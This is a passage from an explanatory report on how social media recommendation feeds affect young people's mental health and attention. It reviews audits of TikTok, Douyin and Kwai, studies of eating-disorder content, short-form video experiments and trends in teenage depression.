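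The same researchers built a small imitation of Instagram on which 194 people posted memes and then saw their likes drop from around 30 a post to between 6 and 18. The mood of the 16- to 20-year-olds fell by about 6 points on the study's scale, compared with 2.7 for adults. So a sudden loss of approval seems to hurt teenagers more than adults, at least for a few minutes.

However, these likes were for the participants' own posts. A 15-year-old who watches strangers' videos all evening and never posts anything gets no likes. The brain research has a similar limitation. *The Developing Brain in the Digital Era* describes an experiment in which 34 adolescents in a scanner viewed photographs from a simulated Instagram, with like counts that the researchers had made up. Such a task can measure how teenagers respond to signs of popularity, but no recommender system chose the photographs.

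The argument about social comparison bears most directly on what a feed contains. A teenager who once compared herself with 30 classmates can now compare herself with the most admired faces and bodies on the platform, and if looking at them holds her attention, the feed will supply more. This is plausible, but the evidence about likes hardly tests it, because hiding like counts doesn't remove those faces and bodies from the feed. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Instagram tried hiding the counts, users' self-reported negative comparison fell by 2% and their general well-being didn't change.

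*Neural Reactivity to Social Reward Moderates the Association Between Social Media Use* draws on the theory that teenagers who respond strongly to their peers benefit more from good company and suffer more from bad. If so, a feed would be unusually harmful to some teenagers and unusually good for others, so age alone would be a poor guide to who is at risk.

### The companies' reply

People in the industry object that this criticism misdescribes their aims. In *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, write that Instagram's ranking aims at "user value" and not at the longest possible visit. They argue that a company that wants to last can't make its users miserable. They accept that relying too much on engagement can favour people's short-term interests over their long-term satisfaction,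 and they offer surveys as a partial remedy.

In some company experiments, the first few weeks of results were a misleading guide to how a ranking change would affect engagement in the long run. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse and removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

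Retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, is therefore a better target than session length, but it is still a crude one. In the two-selves model, a user who gets a benefit of 1 returns just as reliably as one who gets 5, so the company finds out that something is wrong only when the benefit drops below zero. In practice, retention is a more sensitive measure, which helps the companies' argument. People have better things to do on some days than on others, so they will skip a feed that is barely worth opening more often, and retention will fall before they quit altogether. But habit can weaken this signal, since people may keep returning to something they would prefer to use less.

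Surveys can detect problems that don't show up in retention data. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they wanted to stay and comparing the answer with how long they did stay, which would give an estimate of p. They warn against simply minimising the difference, because users who never open the app also have no regrets about how long they spent on it.

Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop already used surveys about individual posts to help rank their feeds. But like YouTube, they have to predict most of the answers, and one platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between its predictions and people's real answers.

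Changes to ranking typically move broad measures of well-being by less than 0.05 SD, but participants in the workshop pointed out that these averages can hide larger effects on a few people. Diet videos may be harmless to most people who see them but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder, who may also be the most likely to watch them to the end.

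## What do feeds show to vulnerable young users?

If a person with an eating disorder watches diet videos to the end, a feed that ranks by engagement should show them more. Surveys give only a rough idea of whether this happens. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Feed recommendations are the most common way teens encounter self-harm content*, about one in three secondary school pupils in England had come across self-harm content online in the past month. Most had never looked for it, and it typically appeared in their feeds. But pupils can't say what share of their feed it made up, or whether the feed would have shown it to any user. Researchers investigate these questions with audits, which test what individual feeds show.

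### Two ways to audit a feed

In one kind of audit, researchers create accounts and program them to behave in a set way. If two accounts differ only in, say, how long they watch sad videos, the researchers can attribute any consistent difference between the feeds to that. This is good evidence of how the recommender system responds to behaviour, but it can't show how many teenagers behave like the accounts.

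The other kind of study uses data from real people. TikTok lets users download a record of the videos it has shown them, and some donate it to researchers. These records show what people saw, but researchers don't control how they used the app. If a depressed teenager's feed is full of sad videos, she may have searched for them, lingered over them, or followed a friend who posts them.

Neither method measures harm by itself. A simulated account has no real user whose mood could suffer, and researchers have to combine a donated viewing history with questions about the viewer's health.

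### TikTok after a search about depression

Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, ran 30 new TikTok accounts during the first week of January 2026 and recorded 8,727 recommended videos. The accounts searched only on the first day. Half searched for phrases that expressed distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half searched for help, with phrases such as "mental health advice".

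Each account then watched 40 videos a day in its For You feed. A language model checked whether each video was about mental health, and the account kept watching or moved on depending on the behaviour it was imitating. The accounts never liked a video or followed anyone.

| Behaviour | Time on mental health videos | Time on other videos | Mental health share of feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | about 32 s | about 7 s | about 45% |
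| Passive | 6–8 s | 6–8 s | 16–20% |
| Avoidant | about 7 s | about 32 s | 11–13% |

The engaged accounts therefore got about 18 mental health videos a day and the avoidant ones about five. The wording of the first search hardly affected these totals, but it changed the mix. Among engaged accounts, those that had asked for help got more potentially supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress got more potentially harmful ones. Harmful videos still reached the accounts that had asked for help. The most common kinds were relentless positivity and encouragement to self-diagnose, while videos about suicide and self-harm were somewhat rarer.

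After the first day, accounts that had made the same searches differed only in how long they watched, so the results are strong evidence that a few extra seconds per video can fill a feed with mental health content. Jamie and colleagues also conclude that a single search has a lasting effect on a feed, because mental health videos never disappeared from the passive and avoidant accounts. This is less certain because every account had made a search, so there is no way to tell how many of these videos TikTok would have shown a new account anyway.

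The language model's labels are also rough. When a person checked 100 of the videos, the model scored about 65% at spotting potentially harmful ones, on a measure that combines missed videos with false alarms. If both errors were equally common, the model missed about a third of the harmful videos, and about a third of those it flagged were harmless. These errors matter less for comparisons between accounts, because the model probably made similar mistakes for all of them.

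### Simulated teenagers on Douyin and Kwai

For *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 683 pupils aged 12 to 17 about their habits, then set up 12 accounts to resemble Chinese teenagers of about 13, 15 and 17 on Douyin and on Kwai, Kuaishou's app. Three accounts had no history. With each of the other nine, the researchers first liked 10 to 20 ordinary videos, such as ones about campus life, and followed 30 to 50 typical creators. After that, the accounts were used only to watch videos.

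In July, October and December 2025, the accounts received 168,165 videos, and a trained classifier labelled 6.11% of them as potentially harmful to teenagers. More than half of these presented minors in a sexualised way, and another 17% showed dangerous stunts. Self-injury and extreme body modification made up 3.8% of the harmful videos, or about one in 440 of all videos. These rates can't be compared with those in the TikTok audit because the two studies' definitions of harm are too different.

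The 6.11% figure is probably too high. In testing, the classifier wrongly flagged 3.43% of harmless videos. At that rate, more than half of the videos it flagged in real feeds would be false alarms. Its real false-alarm rate must be lower, since it flagged only 2.65% of videos in one large sample from Douyin and none of the 8,551 it checked in Youth Mode, a restricted setting that most of the surveyed teenagers didn't use. Still, even a good classifier can greatly overstate how common harmful videos are when they are rare.

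Zhou and colleagues followed two accounts through a national crackdown in September 2025 on content harmful to teenagers. Between July and October, the share of harmful content fell from 14.64% to 2.90% for one account and from 12.92% to 3.14% for the other, and both stayed below 4% in December. Such a large drop suggests that what a feed shows depends heavily on what the company allows on the platform. But the study followed only two accounts, and the end of the school holidays between July and October may also have contributed to the drop.

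An account's stated age, gender and location made almost no difference to its feed, but its behaviour may matter much more. On 6 December, one account opened the comments under more than 50 harmful videos, without liking or writing anything. Harmful videos had made up 4% of its feed in October. They made up 32% that day and 51% the next, then fell to 12–13% within a week. Only one account did this, so we can't tell how often feeds change this much.

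### The campaign groups' tests

Campaign groups have published more alarming results from simpler tests. In 2022, the Center for Countering Digital Hate created TikTok accounts for fictional 13-year-olds and used them to pause on and like videos about body image and mental health. It reported that TikTok showed one account suicide content within 2.6 minutes and another eating disorder content within eight. Amnesty International used automated accounts, also posing as 13-year-olds, to signal an interest in mental health. It reported in 2023 that after five or six hours, nearly half of the videos in their feeds were potentially harmful, about ten times as many as in the feeds of accounts that hadn't signalled that interest. Media Matters, a US media watchdog, searched for weight-loss advice from one new account and found its feed full of pro-eating-disorder content within a few days.

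TikTok objected that the Center's test was small and short, that real people don't use the app in this way, and that the Center had counted positive videos, such as stories of recovery, along with negative ones. The complaint about realism is partly fair, because an account that likes every sad video and skips everything else is an extreme case, and most teenagers have other interests that also shape their feeds. It applies less to the audit by Jamie and colleagues, whose accounts only watched some videos for 25 seconds longer. A lonely 15-year-old could easily do that without noticing. The complaint about recovery stories is harder to answer, because researchers often disagree about which videos are harmful, and the same video may affect two viewers differently.

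### Do audits give the same answer twice?

For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues spent five months trying to repeat earlier audits with simulated accounts. Those audits tested which actions personalise a feed and didn't examine mental health, but they used the same basic method. One research team's published code was incomplete, and another's was no longer available. TikTok had changed its website and now showed far more advertisements and livestreams. It banned five of the new accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the audit couldn't go ahead.

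The earlier audits had found that following a creator affected the feed most and that watching a video counted about as much as liking it, but in early 2025, watching had the strongest effect. TikTok may have changed its system, but the audits' methods may also explain the difference. Some earlier accounts had watched the videos they were supposed to like for a smaller share of their length than the others. In the new audit, TikTok's records contained hardly any of the likes and follows that the accounts had made through its website, so the recommender system may never have used them.

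How similar two feeds appear also depends on the measure. Mosnar and colleagues compared the hashtags of the videos in each feed. By a strict measure, accounts in different countries got almost entirely different videos. By a looser one, their feeds were about 65% alike, compared with 80–90% for accounts in the same country.

Even two accounts that behaved identically had feeds only about 10% alike on the strict measure, so chance plays a large part in any one feed, and Jamie and colleagues had only five accounts in each group. The gap between 45% and 11–20% is too wide for chance to explain, but smaller differences in the mix of harmful and supportive videos might not appear in a repeat audit. An audit's exposure rates are best read as measurements of one app in one month.

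### The feeds of people who are already struggling

Data donated by real users avoid the problem of unrealistic accounts. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok had shown over a month to 42 people with eating disorders, mostly anorexia, and 49 people without. According to Psychology Perspective's *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, the feeds of people with eating disorders were 146% more likely to deliver videos about appearance, 142% more likely to deliver exercise videos and 335% more likely to deliver dieting videos. They were 4,343% more likely, or about 44 times as likely, to deliver videos that promote eating disorders. People whose feeds leaned further towards such content also had more severe symptoms.

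Such a large multiple is possible partly because these videos are very rare in other people's feeds. In *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026), pro-eating-disorder videos made up 1.2% of the feeds of 42 people with eating disorders, aged 16 to 38, on average. That average is misleading, because half of the participants had a share of 0.3% or less, while the highest share was 20%. This time, the researchers found no link between the number of such videos and the severity of symptoms, but with only 42 people they could reliably detect only a fairly strong correlation, of about 0.4 or more.

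Meta found a similar pattern among teenagers on Instagram, according to an internal document described in Reuters' *Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens* (2025). During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, and staff then reviewed samples of what each had seen over three months. The full story, carried by Deccan Chronicle, reports that among the 223 who often felt bad, 10.5% of the content they saw prominently displayed or judged bodies, or related to disordered eating, compared with 3.3% for the rest. A wider category of sensitive material, including violence and suffering, made up 27% of what the first group saw and 13.6% of what the rest saw.

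Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive material, most of which didn't break Instagram's rules. A Meta spokesperson said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that since July 2025 Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content teenagers saw.

### Does the feed follow a mood or cause it?

These differences could exist even if feeds never made anyone worse. Meta's researchers wrote that they couldn't establish the causal direction, because teenagers who already felt bad about their bodies might be seeking the material out. The review *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* describes some evidence for this, a study in which people with more disordered eating at the start engaged more with restrictive-eating content on TikTok nine weeks later.

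epocrates' *Content, not screen time, tied to depression* (2026) summarises a study by Carole Leung and colleagues of 60 students with an average age of 20. The researchers took videos from each student's TikTok or Instagram account and sorted those about friendships and romance into positive, neutral and negative. Students with more depressive symptoms had fewer positive videos and more negative and neutral ones, even after the researchers adjusted for sex and screen time. These students' brain activity also showed a pattern associated with negative emotion when they watched videos from their own accounts, but not when they watched generally popular videos.

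This fits the idea that a gloomy feed is bad for people, but also the idea that gloomy people train their feeds. Low mood doesn't always lead people to gloomy material, though. *How to Hack Media Choices to Improve Mental Health* (Russell, 2026) describes research in which lonely students tended to choose media likely to make them feel worse, whereas depressed or anxious students tended to choose media that might improve their mood. If that is typical, deliberate choice alone is a less likely explanation for the depressed students' feeds in Leung's study. However, a feed responds to what people linger over as well as what they choose, and they may linger over things they would never choose.

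Experiments provide better evidence that content can affect how people feel. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* covers 22 experimental studies of TikTok content and body image or eating disorders. People who watched videos of workouts or thin dancers, for example, were less satisfied with their bodies afterwards than people who watched unrelated videos. In *EEG reveals the cognitive impact of polarized content* (2025), a week of mostly positive short videos affected participants' emotions very differently from a week of mostly negative ones. But researchers chose the videos in these experiments, so the results don't show how much damage a real feed does.

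Together, the two directions make a loop. A sad teenager lingers over sad videos, the feed shows her more of them, and they make her sadder, so she lingers longer. This loop can level off. Suppose an unhappy week raises the share of sad videos in her feed by 10 percentage points, and each rise lowers her mood enough to cause another half as large. The total rise is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which approaches 20 points, double the original effect. If each rise caused another at least as large, the share would keep growing until something else stopped it.

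Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth for teenagers. The engaged accounts in the TikTok audit levelled off at about 45%, but the audit tested only how the feed responds to watching, because the accounts had no feelings. Leung's team is now collecting data from 13- to 16-year-olds for a possible long-term study, which could show whether changes in the feed come before changes in mood.

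The New York Times' *The breakup loop and why the TikTok algorithm may keep you heartbroken* quotes TikTok as accepting that a video about a break-up can "inadvertently reinforce a negative personal experience". In 2021, TikTok said it had designed its main feed to interrupt repetitive patterns and was testing ways to avoid clusters of videos that would be harmless individually.

Teenagers also complain about repetition. The University of Bristol's *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time* describes interviews with 27 people aged 14 to 19, who showed researchers their TikTok and Instagram feeds. Repeated exposure often mattered more to them than any single post, and videos that were supportive at first could become a burden. Pressing "not interested" helped little, and an argument in the comments could register as interest.

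### When recommendations help

Removing every video about mental illness would also remove material that people value. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (Milton, Runningen and colleagues, 2026) points out that social media is the best support many people with a mental illness can get, because of stigma and a shortage of services. A clinician told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that some patients had come for therapy because of a TikTok video, although she thought most people who found a diagnosis on TikTok simply adopted it. In a survey by the UK eating disorder charity Beat, 77% of respondents felt that online spaces could be positive for people with eating disorders.

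But supportive and harmful videos are hard to separate. In *Blurring the Boundaries*, Griffiths and colleagues examined 250 TikTok posts with recovery hashtags and found that half contained something that could reinforce an eating disorder, such as weight comparisons. Among the 42 patients, those who received more recovery videos also received more pro-eating-disorder videos. The correlation was 0.91, or 0.81 after adjusting for the total number of videos they saw.

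In *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people aged 18 to 25 with experience of disordered eating. Some described watching a single recovery video and then getting a run of harmful ones. The likely explanation is that embeddings group videos by audience, and a person trying to recover may watch both kinds. The system can then treat videos that encourage her to eat and videos that encourage her to starve as one interest.

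## Does short-form video weaken attention?

Critics of short-form video object to its format as well as its content, such as feeds full of diet videos. They suspect that hours of quick clips, each replaceable with a swipe, make it harder to concentrate on anything slower, even if every clip is harmless. In surveys, people who feel hooked on short videos report much worse attention. But time spent watching has a far weaker link with attention, and the few experiments are either small or test something broader than short videos.

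### What researchers mean by attention

The word covers several abilities. Sustained attention is the ability to stay focused on one dull task. In a test called the gradCPT, pictures of cities and mountains fade into one another for five minutes. People press the space bar for every city and do nothing for a mountain. Nine in ten pictures are cities, so anyone whose mind wanders soon presses for a mountain too. The score, called d′, takes account of both missed cities and wrong presses:

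d′ = z(share of cities pressed) − z(share of mountains pressed)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. Someone who presses for 98% of cities and 24% of mountains scores 2.05 − (−0.71) = 2.76.

Inhibitory control is the ability to hold back an automatic response. The gradCPT requires it as well as sustained attention, because participants must not press the space bar when they see a mountain. A poor score can therefore reflect weak inhibitory control or weak sustained attention.

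Prospective memory is the ability to remember to do something later, such as taking a pill after lunch, while busy with something else. Researchers test it by giving people a task and asking them to do something different whenever a certain word appears.

Everyday inattentiveness includes losing belongings and leaving homework unfinished. Parents or young people rate it on questionnaires that often list the symptoms of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A high rating isn't a diagnosis, and performing poorly for five minutes on the gradCPT doesn't mean that a child can't follow a lesson.

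### How short videos might affect it

A feed of 20-second clips changes the subject about three times a minute. Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues (2023), in *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions*, describe two theories of why interruptions do damage. In one, the original task fades from memory while people do something else. In the other, part of their attention stays on the interruption after it ends. Either effect should appear within minutes and might wear off as quickly.

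Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the endless scroll?*, suggest that repeated exposure to fast, personalised videos may change what people find rewarding. Someone used to swiping past dull clips on TikTok may give up sooner on a textbook, where one dull page may follow another. If people do become habituated to quick rewards, the effect should build up over months and persist after they put the phone away.

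Short videos may also take time away from reading and sleep, which help people concentrate. Reading gives practice in staying with one subject, and tired pupils struggle to concentrate. In that case, the harm wouldn't depend on the pace of the videos, since a teenager who stayed up watching a slow three-hour film would be just as tired in class.

### What the surveys find

*Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025), the largest synthesis, pools 71 studies of 98,299 people. Heavier use of short-form video was correlated with poorer attention (−0.38) and inhibitory control (−0.41), and the pattern was similar in young people and adults. Few studies measured memory or reasoning. The correlation with poorer mental health was weaker overall (−0.21), but stronger for stress (−0.34) and anxiety (−0.33) than for mental health as a whole. Nguyen and colleagues found no link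 with body image or self-esteem, perhaps because the videos people watch are so varied.

The results of these studies depend heavily on how they define "use". The US magazine Reason (2025) points out that in the same data, poorer cognition was only very weakly linked to time spent watching. Cognition had a correlation of −0.37 with addiction scores and −0.55 with emotional attachment to the apps.

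In *Association Between Short-Form Video Use and Mental Health*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same split across 58 studies covering 96,676 people. They separated problematic use, which feels compulsive and interferes with life, from routine use, measured by hours or frequency. The table gives their pooled correlations.

| Outcome | All use | Problematic use | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
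| Depression | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Anxiety | 0.26 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| Stress | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.23 (one study) |

The correlation of 0.09 between routine use and depression is fragile, because leaving out any one of several studies makes it statistically indistinguishable from zero. Problematic use also correlated with loneliness (0.33) and boredom (0.42).

Of Tang's 58 studies, 55 came from China and 52 were cross-sectional, meaning they surveyed people only once and can't show whether the videos or the distress came first.

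Ebster and colleagues reviewed 42 studies of people aged 25 and under, again mostly Chinese and 88% cross-sectional. Heavy users tended to be more inattentive and impulsive and to have poorer working memory. Ebster's team rated the certainty of this evidence using GRADE, a standard scale from high to very low. Observational studies start at low, and reviewers mark them down for faults such as small samples or indirect measures. Twelve of the 42 stayed at low and the other 30 fell to very low. None of the studies took viewing times from phones or apps, so the figures rely on what people remembered. The threshold for "excessive" use also ranged from more than two hours a day to more than seven.

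The review includes two brain studies, which look more objective but have the same difficulty showing cause. In one, 14 Austrian students who watched short videos for over four hours a day had a smaller brain response to rare shapes on a screen than 15 who watched for under three hours. That may be a sign of weaker attention, but the students had chosen how much to watch long before the study.

### What an addiction questionnaire measures

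Addiction scores can correlate with poor attention partly because the scales include questions about attention. For *Reels to Remembrance* (2025), Al-Leimon, Pan and colleagues surveyed 1,029 Jordanian university students with a short addiction scale. The scale covers failed attempts to cut down, effects on social life, agitation without the apps, and difficulty focusing on studies because of them. Students with higher scores also rated their attention as worse, but the two measures partly overlap.

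A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a scale has four questions and only the one about focus correlates with attention, at −0.6. If the answers to any two questions correlate at 0.4, the whole scale correlates with attention at −0.2. That one question would produce about half the correlation that Nguyen and colleagues found.

Self-report can add to the overlap, because a student who is feeling low may judge both her phone habits and her concentration harshly. Some "addiction" measures, by contrast, really just measure viewing time. One study in Ebster's review classed anyone who watched for one to two hours a day as mildly addicted, which would include many ordinary teenagers.

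Researchers still have good reason to ask about compulsion, because a count of hours treats two hours of videos on a free afternoon the same as two hours that a pupil meant to spend asleep. Another study in the review asked 249 school pupils how often their TikTok use got in the way of their goals. The frequency of these lapses had a correlation of 0.53 with putting off going to bed, compared with 0.28 for time on the app. Compulsive use may therefore be the harmful part, and studies of hours may miss it. If so, the surveys describe a minority who can't stop, and give little reason to think short videos weaken the attention of everyone who watches them.

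When researchers count hours of viewing, the differences in attention are small. Chiencharoenthanakij, Yothamart and colleagues (2025), in *Short‐Form Video Media Use Is Associated With Greater Inattentive Symptoms*, asked the guardians of 528 Thai children aged 6 to 12 about the children's short-video use, total screen time and symptoms of inattention. Each extra daily hour of short videos was associated with an 8% higher inattention score, or 4% after adjustment for total screen time, parenting and other factors. The average score was 9.0, with a standard deviation (SD) of 5.7, so 4% is about 0.36 points, or 0.06 SD. A child who watched three more hours a day than another would score about 0.2 SD worse. The link was stronger among younger children, and there was no link with hyperactivity after adjustment.

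### Ten minutes of TikTok

Chiossi and colleagues tested memory for intentions directly. They asked 60 people aged 19 to 34 to judge whether strings of letters were real German words. If the word was "blue", "purple" or "green", participants had to remember to press a special key instead. They did 160 ordinary trials and 16 with colour words, took a ten-minute break, and then repeated the task. During the break, they scrolled through their own TikTok or Twitter feed, watched a YouTube video chosen from a list of ten, or rested without a screen.

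The TikTok group responded correctly to 80% of the colour words before the break and 49% afterwards, a fall from about 13 out of 16 to about eight. The other three groups hardly changed. The TikTok users could still tell words from non-words as well as before, so their scores fell because they forgot the extra instruction, not simply because they had become tired or careless.

This is a very large effect, and it comes from 15 people. The comparison between apps is also weaker because participants were not randomly assigned to an app. Chiossi and colleagues randomly assigned them either to rest or to use the app on which they already spent the most time, so that everyone would have a personalised feed. The TikTok group therefore consisted of regular TikTok users, who may differ from regular Twitter users in how they return to a task. The TikTok group did well before the break, however, so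 any such difference would have to be in how they react to interruptions.

Twitter also changes the subject quickly, and YouTube also shows video, yet neither did measurable harm. Chiossi and colleagues suspect that combining the two matters. *Context-switching in short-form videos* (Barton and Smyth, 2025) examined switching more closely, with 45 participants and a similar task. People who could swipe through short videos as often as they liked got worse at remembering their intentions, whereas people with limited switching got better. The decline supports the idea that rapid switching is to blame. The improvement is harder to explain, since nobody had predicted it, and with so few people in each group it may be due to chance.

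Cutting a film into clips may also make it harder to learn from. PsyPost's *The illusion of learning from short videos* describes an experiment in which 180 students watched ten minutes of travel footage, either as a continuous documentary or as short videos with the same facts and number of words. The students who watched the short videos did worse on a surprise quiz immediately afterwards. The quiz tested memory of the videos themselves, so the result is more relevant to teaching with short videos than to their effect on concentration later in the day.

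None of this shows lasting damage. Chiossi and colleagues began the second round as soon as the break ended, so the effect could have worn off within the hour. Even a brief effect would be a nuisance for a pupil who checks TikTok between lessons and then forgets to hand in her homework. That would be a reason to keep phones out of the school day, but it wouldn't imply that years of watching had changed how well she can concentrate.

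### Two weeks without mobile internet

The best trial of a longer change in phone use blocked far more than short videos. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 American and Canadian iPhone users, aged 32 on average, who agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. The researchers randomly assigned them to start immediately or two weeks later.

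In the group that started the block immediately, phone use fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. The group's average d′ on the gradCPT rose from 2.75 to 2.91, while the waiting group's fell from 2.85 to 2.81. After the waiting group had its own block, its average rose to 3.00. Practice can't explain these gains, because the waiting group had the same practice and improved only after its block.

Castelo and colleagues compare the gain to being ten years younger, or to a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and adults with ADHD. The change on the test itself is modest. Someone who presses for 98% of cities would wrongly press for about 20% of mountains, down from about 24%.

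Mental health and well-being improved more than attention, with effect sizes of 0.57 and 0.46 compared with 0.24. Each figure is the average change divided by the spread of individual changes, so it isn't directly comparable with effects in ordinary SD. Castelo and colleagues note that the effect on depression was larger than the average for antidepressants, but warn that the samples and treatments are very different. Expectations also matter, because antidepressant trials usually give the control group a dummy pill, so both groups can hope to feel better, whereas Castelo's control group knew it was waiting. The gradCPT is less open to this problem, because hoping to do well doesn't make the mountains easier to spot.

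The finding that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes is weaker evidence than it seems. In the waiting group, which blocked nothing, 47% improved in well-being over the first two weeks, 52% in mental health and 46% in attention. If the three outcomes varied independently, about 86% of people would improve on at least one by chance. The outcomes are probably somewhat correlated, which would lower the figure, but it would still be high.

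Only 119 of the 467 participants had the block switched on for at least 10 of the 14 days. Castelo and colleagues kept the others in the main analysis, which probably makes the block look less effective than it would be for someone who stuck to it. But the attention results cover only the 244 people with valid tests at all three points, and those who dropped out of the study had started with worse attention and mental health. Most participants also wanted to use their phones less, so the result may not apply to a teenager whose parents impose the block.

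Participants slept a little more, exercised more and saw more of other people during the block. These changes helped explain the gains in mood but not the gain in attention. This is some evidence against lost sleep as the main mechanism, at least in adults over two weeks. Castelo and colleagues suggest that without a constant source of distraction, people get more practice at focusing on one thing. If so, email and news alerts may have harmed attention as much as TikTok did.

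Two weeks after the first group got its internet back, its average d′ was 2.85, about halfway between its two earlier scores. The group was still using phones less than at the start, at 265 minutes a day, so the trial can't show whether the gain would last after a full return to old habits.

### Do inattentive children seek out short videos?

Children who are easily bored may like a feed that immediately replaces anything boring. Surveys fit this explanation as well as they fit the claim that short-form video weakens attention. *The association between ADHD symptoms and different dimensions of problematic use*, a Norwegian survey of 3,568 pupils with an average age of 17, treats problematic social media use as a result of ADHD symptoms and finds a clear link between them. A Chinese study in Ebster's review traces a path from inattention to boredom to problematic viewing. Both effects could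 occur together, and Chiencharoenthanakij and colleagues describe a cycle in which inattentive children are drawn to stimulating videos and overuse them.

Following the same children over time is a better way to separate the two. Karolinska Institutet's *Using social media may impair children's attention* (2025) describes a study by Samson Nivins and colleagues, who followed 8,324 American children for four years from the age of 9 or 10. The children reported how long they spent on social media, watching television or videos, and playing games. Their parents rated their symptoms, so a gloomy child's harsh view of herself couldn't create the link.

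Children who used social media more became gradually more inattentive, though not more hyperactive. Children who were already inattentive did not go on to use social media more. The effect was small for any one child, but Nivins and colleagues argue that it could matter across a population, especially since average use rose from about 30 minutes a day at age 9 to 2.5 hours at 13.

Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reports this as a causal effect, but that claim is too strong because an unmeasured factor could still explain both. *Navigating the adolescent digital playground*, a newer US study, also does not establish whether heavy social media use weakens inhibitory control or weak inhibitory control comes first.

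The study by Nivins and colleagues also doesn't clearly implicate short-form video in particular. Its social media category included Messenger and Snapchat along with TikTok, and time spent watching television or videos had no link with inattention. If fast video were the main cause, that viewing time might show some link too, although it also includes slow films. Torkel Klingberg, one of the researchers, blames messages and notifications, and even the thought that a message might have arrived. If he is right, a teenager who gave up short videos could still be distracted by messages from her friends.

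Scimex's *Genetics may influence childhood attention issues more than screen time* summarises a study of more than 4,200 children in which genes were involved in most of the link between screen time and attention problems. The same inherited traits may make a child both restless and fond of screens. If so, limiting screen time would help less than parents hope. The link that Nivins and colleagues found remained after they allowed for genetic risk of ADHD, but they studied social media, not screen time in general.

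Even if genes explain most of the link between screen use and attention problems, screens could still do harm. A child's inherited restlessness might lead her to spend hours on a feed that makes her more restless. Genes would then account for much of the link, but cutting the hours would still help her.

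## Do trends and surveys tie young people's distress to social media?

As with inattention, it is hard to tell cause from effect in depression and anxiety, but researchers have far more data on these conditions. Teenagers in several rich countries reported more distress during the 2010s, as smartphones and social media spread. Heavy users, especially girls, also report more symptoms of depression than lighter users. Surveys that follow the same young people for years suggest that time spent on social media is unlikely to do much lasting harm to the average teenager. They do less to rule out harm to younger teenagers and to those who feel unable to stop.

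### Rising distress, with a recent improvement

| Population | Measure | First figure | Later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 12–17 | Major depressive episode in past year | 8.1% (2009) | 20.8% (2021), 15.4% (2024), 15.1% (2025) |
| US, 12–17 | Serious thoughts of suicide in past year | 12.9% (2021) | 10.1% (2024), 10.3% (2025) |
| US high school students | Persistent sadness or hopelessness | 30% (2013) | 42% (2021), 40% (2023) |
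| US, 10–24 | Suicides per 100,000 people | 6.8 (2007) | 11.0 (2021) |
| Australia, 16–24 | Mental disorder | 26% (2007) | 39% (2022) |
| UK girls, 13–16 | Self-harm recorded by family doctors, per 10,000 | 46 (2011) | 77 (2014) |

The first two rows come from a national household survey. SAMHSA (2026), the US mental health agency, published the 2025 results in July. The figures for 2021 and 2024 are from the American Hospital Association (AHA), and the 2009 figure is from Voronoi, a chart website. The figures for high school students are from The Jed Foundation's *New CDC Report Offers Glimpse at Trends in Youth Mental Health* (2024) and ABC News' *High schoolers' mental health shows small improvement in a US government survey*. The suicide rates are from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The Australian figures are from Cotton and Gleeson (2026), *Does time on social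 media make teens anxious and depressed?*, and the British figures are from a 2017 study of medical records by Morgan and colleagues.

Depression among US teenagers has fallen by more than a quarter since 2021, according to SAMHSA's survey. The rate was 15.7% in 2019, before the pandemic, so much of the fall may be the effects of the pandemic wearing off. In Vermont, about a quarter of high school students reported poor mental health in 2025, down from a third in 2023, according to the Vermont Department of Health's *New Data Shows Promising Trends in Youth Mental Health and Substance Use* (2026). But The Jed Foundation's *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health* reports that suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts rose slightly among US teenagers between 2024 and 2025. In 2025, SAMHSA also asked about self-harm without suicidal intent for the first time. 11.2% had done this in the past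 year, and another 5.6% preferred not to answer.

Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable. SAMHSA changed how it ran the survey and has warned against comparing results from 2021 onward with earlier ones, CBS News reported. The Trump administration dismissed all the scientists in charge of the survey before the 2024 results came out, according to KHSU (2025). The dismissals are a reason to seek confirmation from other surveys, though they don't make the recent figures wrong.

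### The case from timing, sex and breadth

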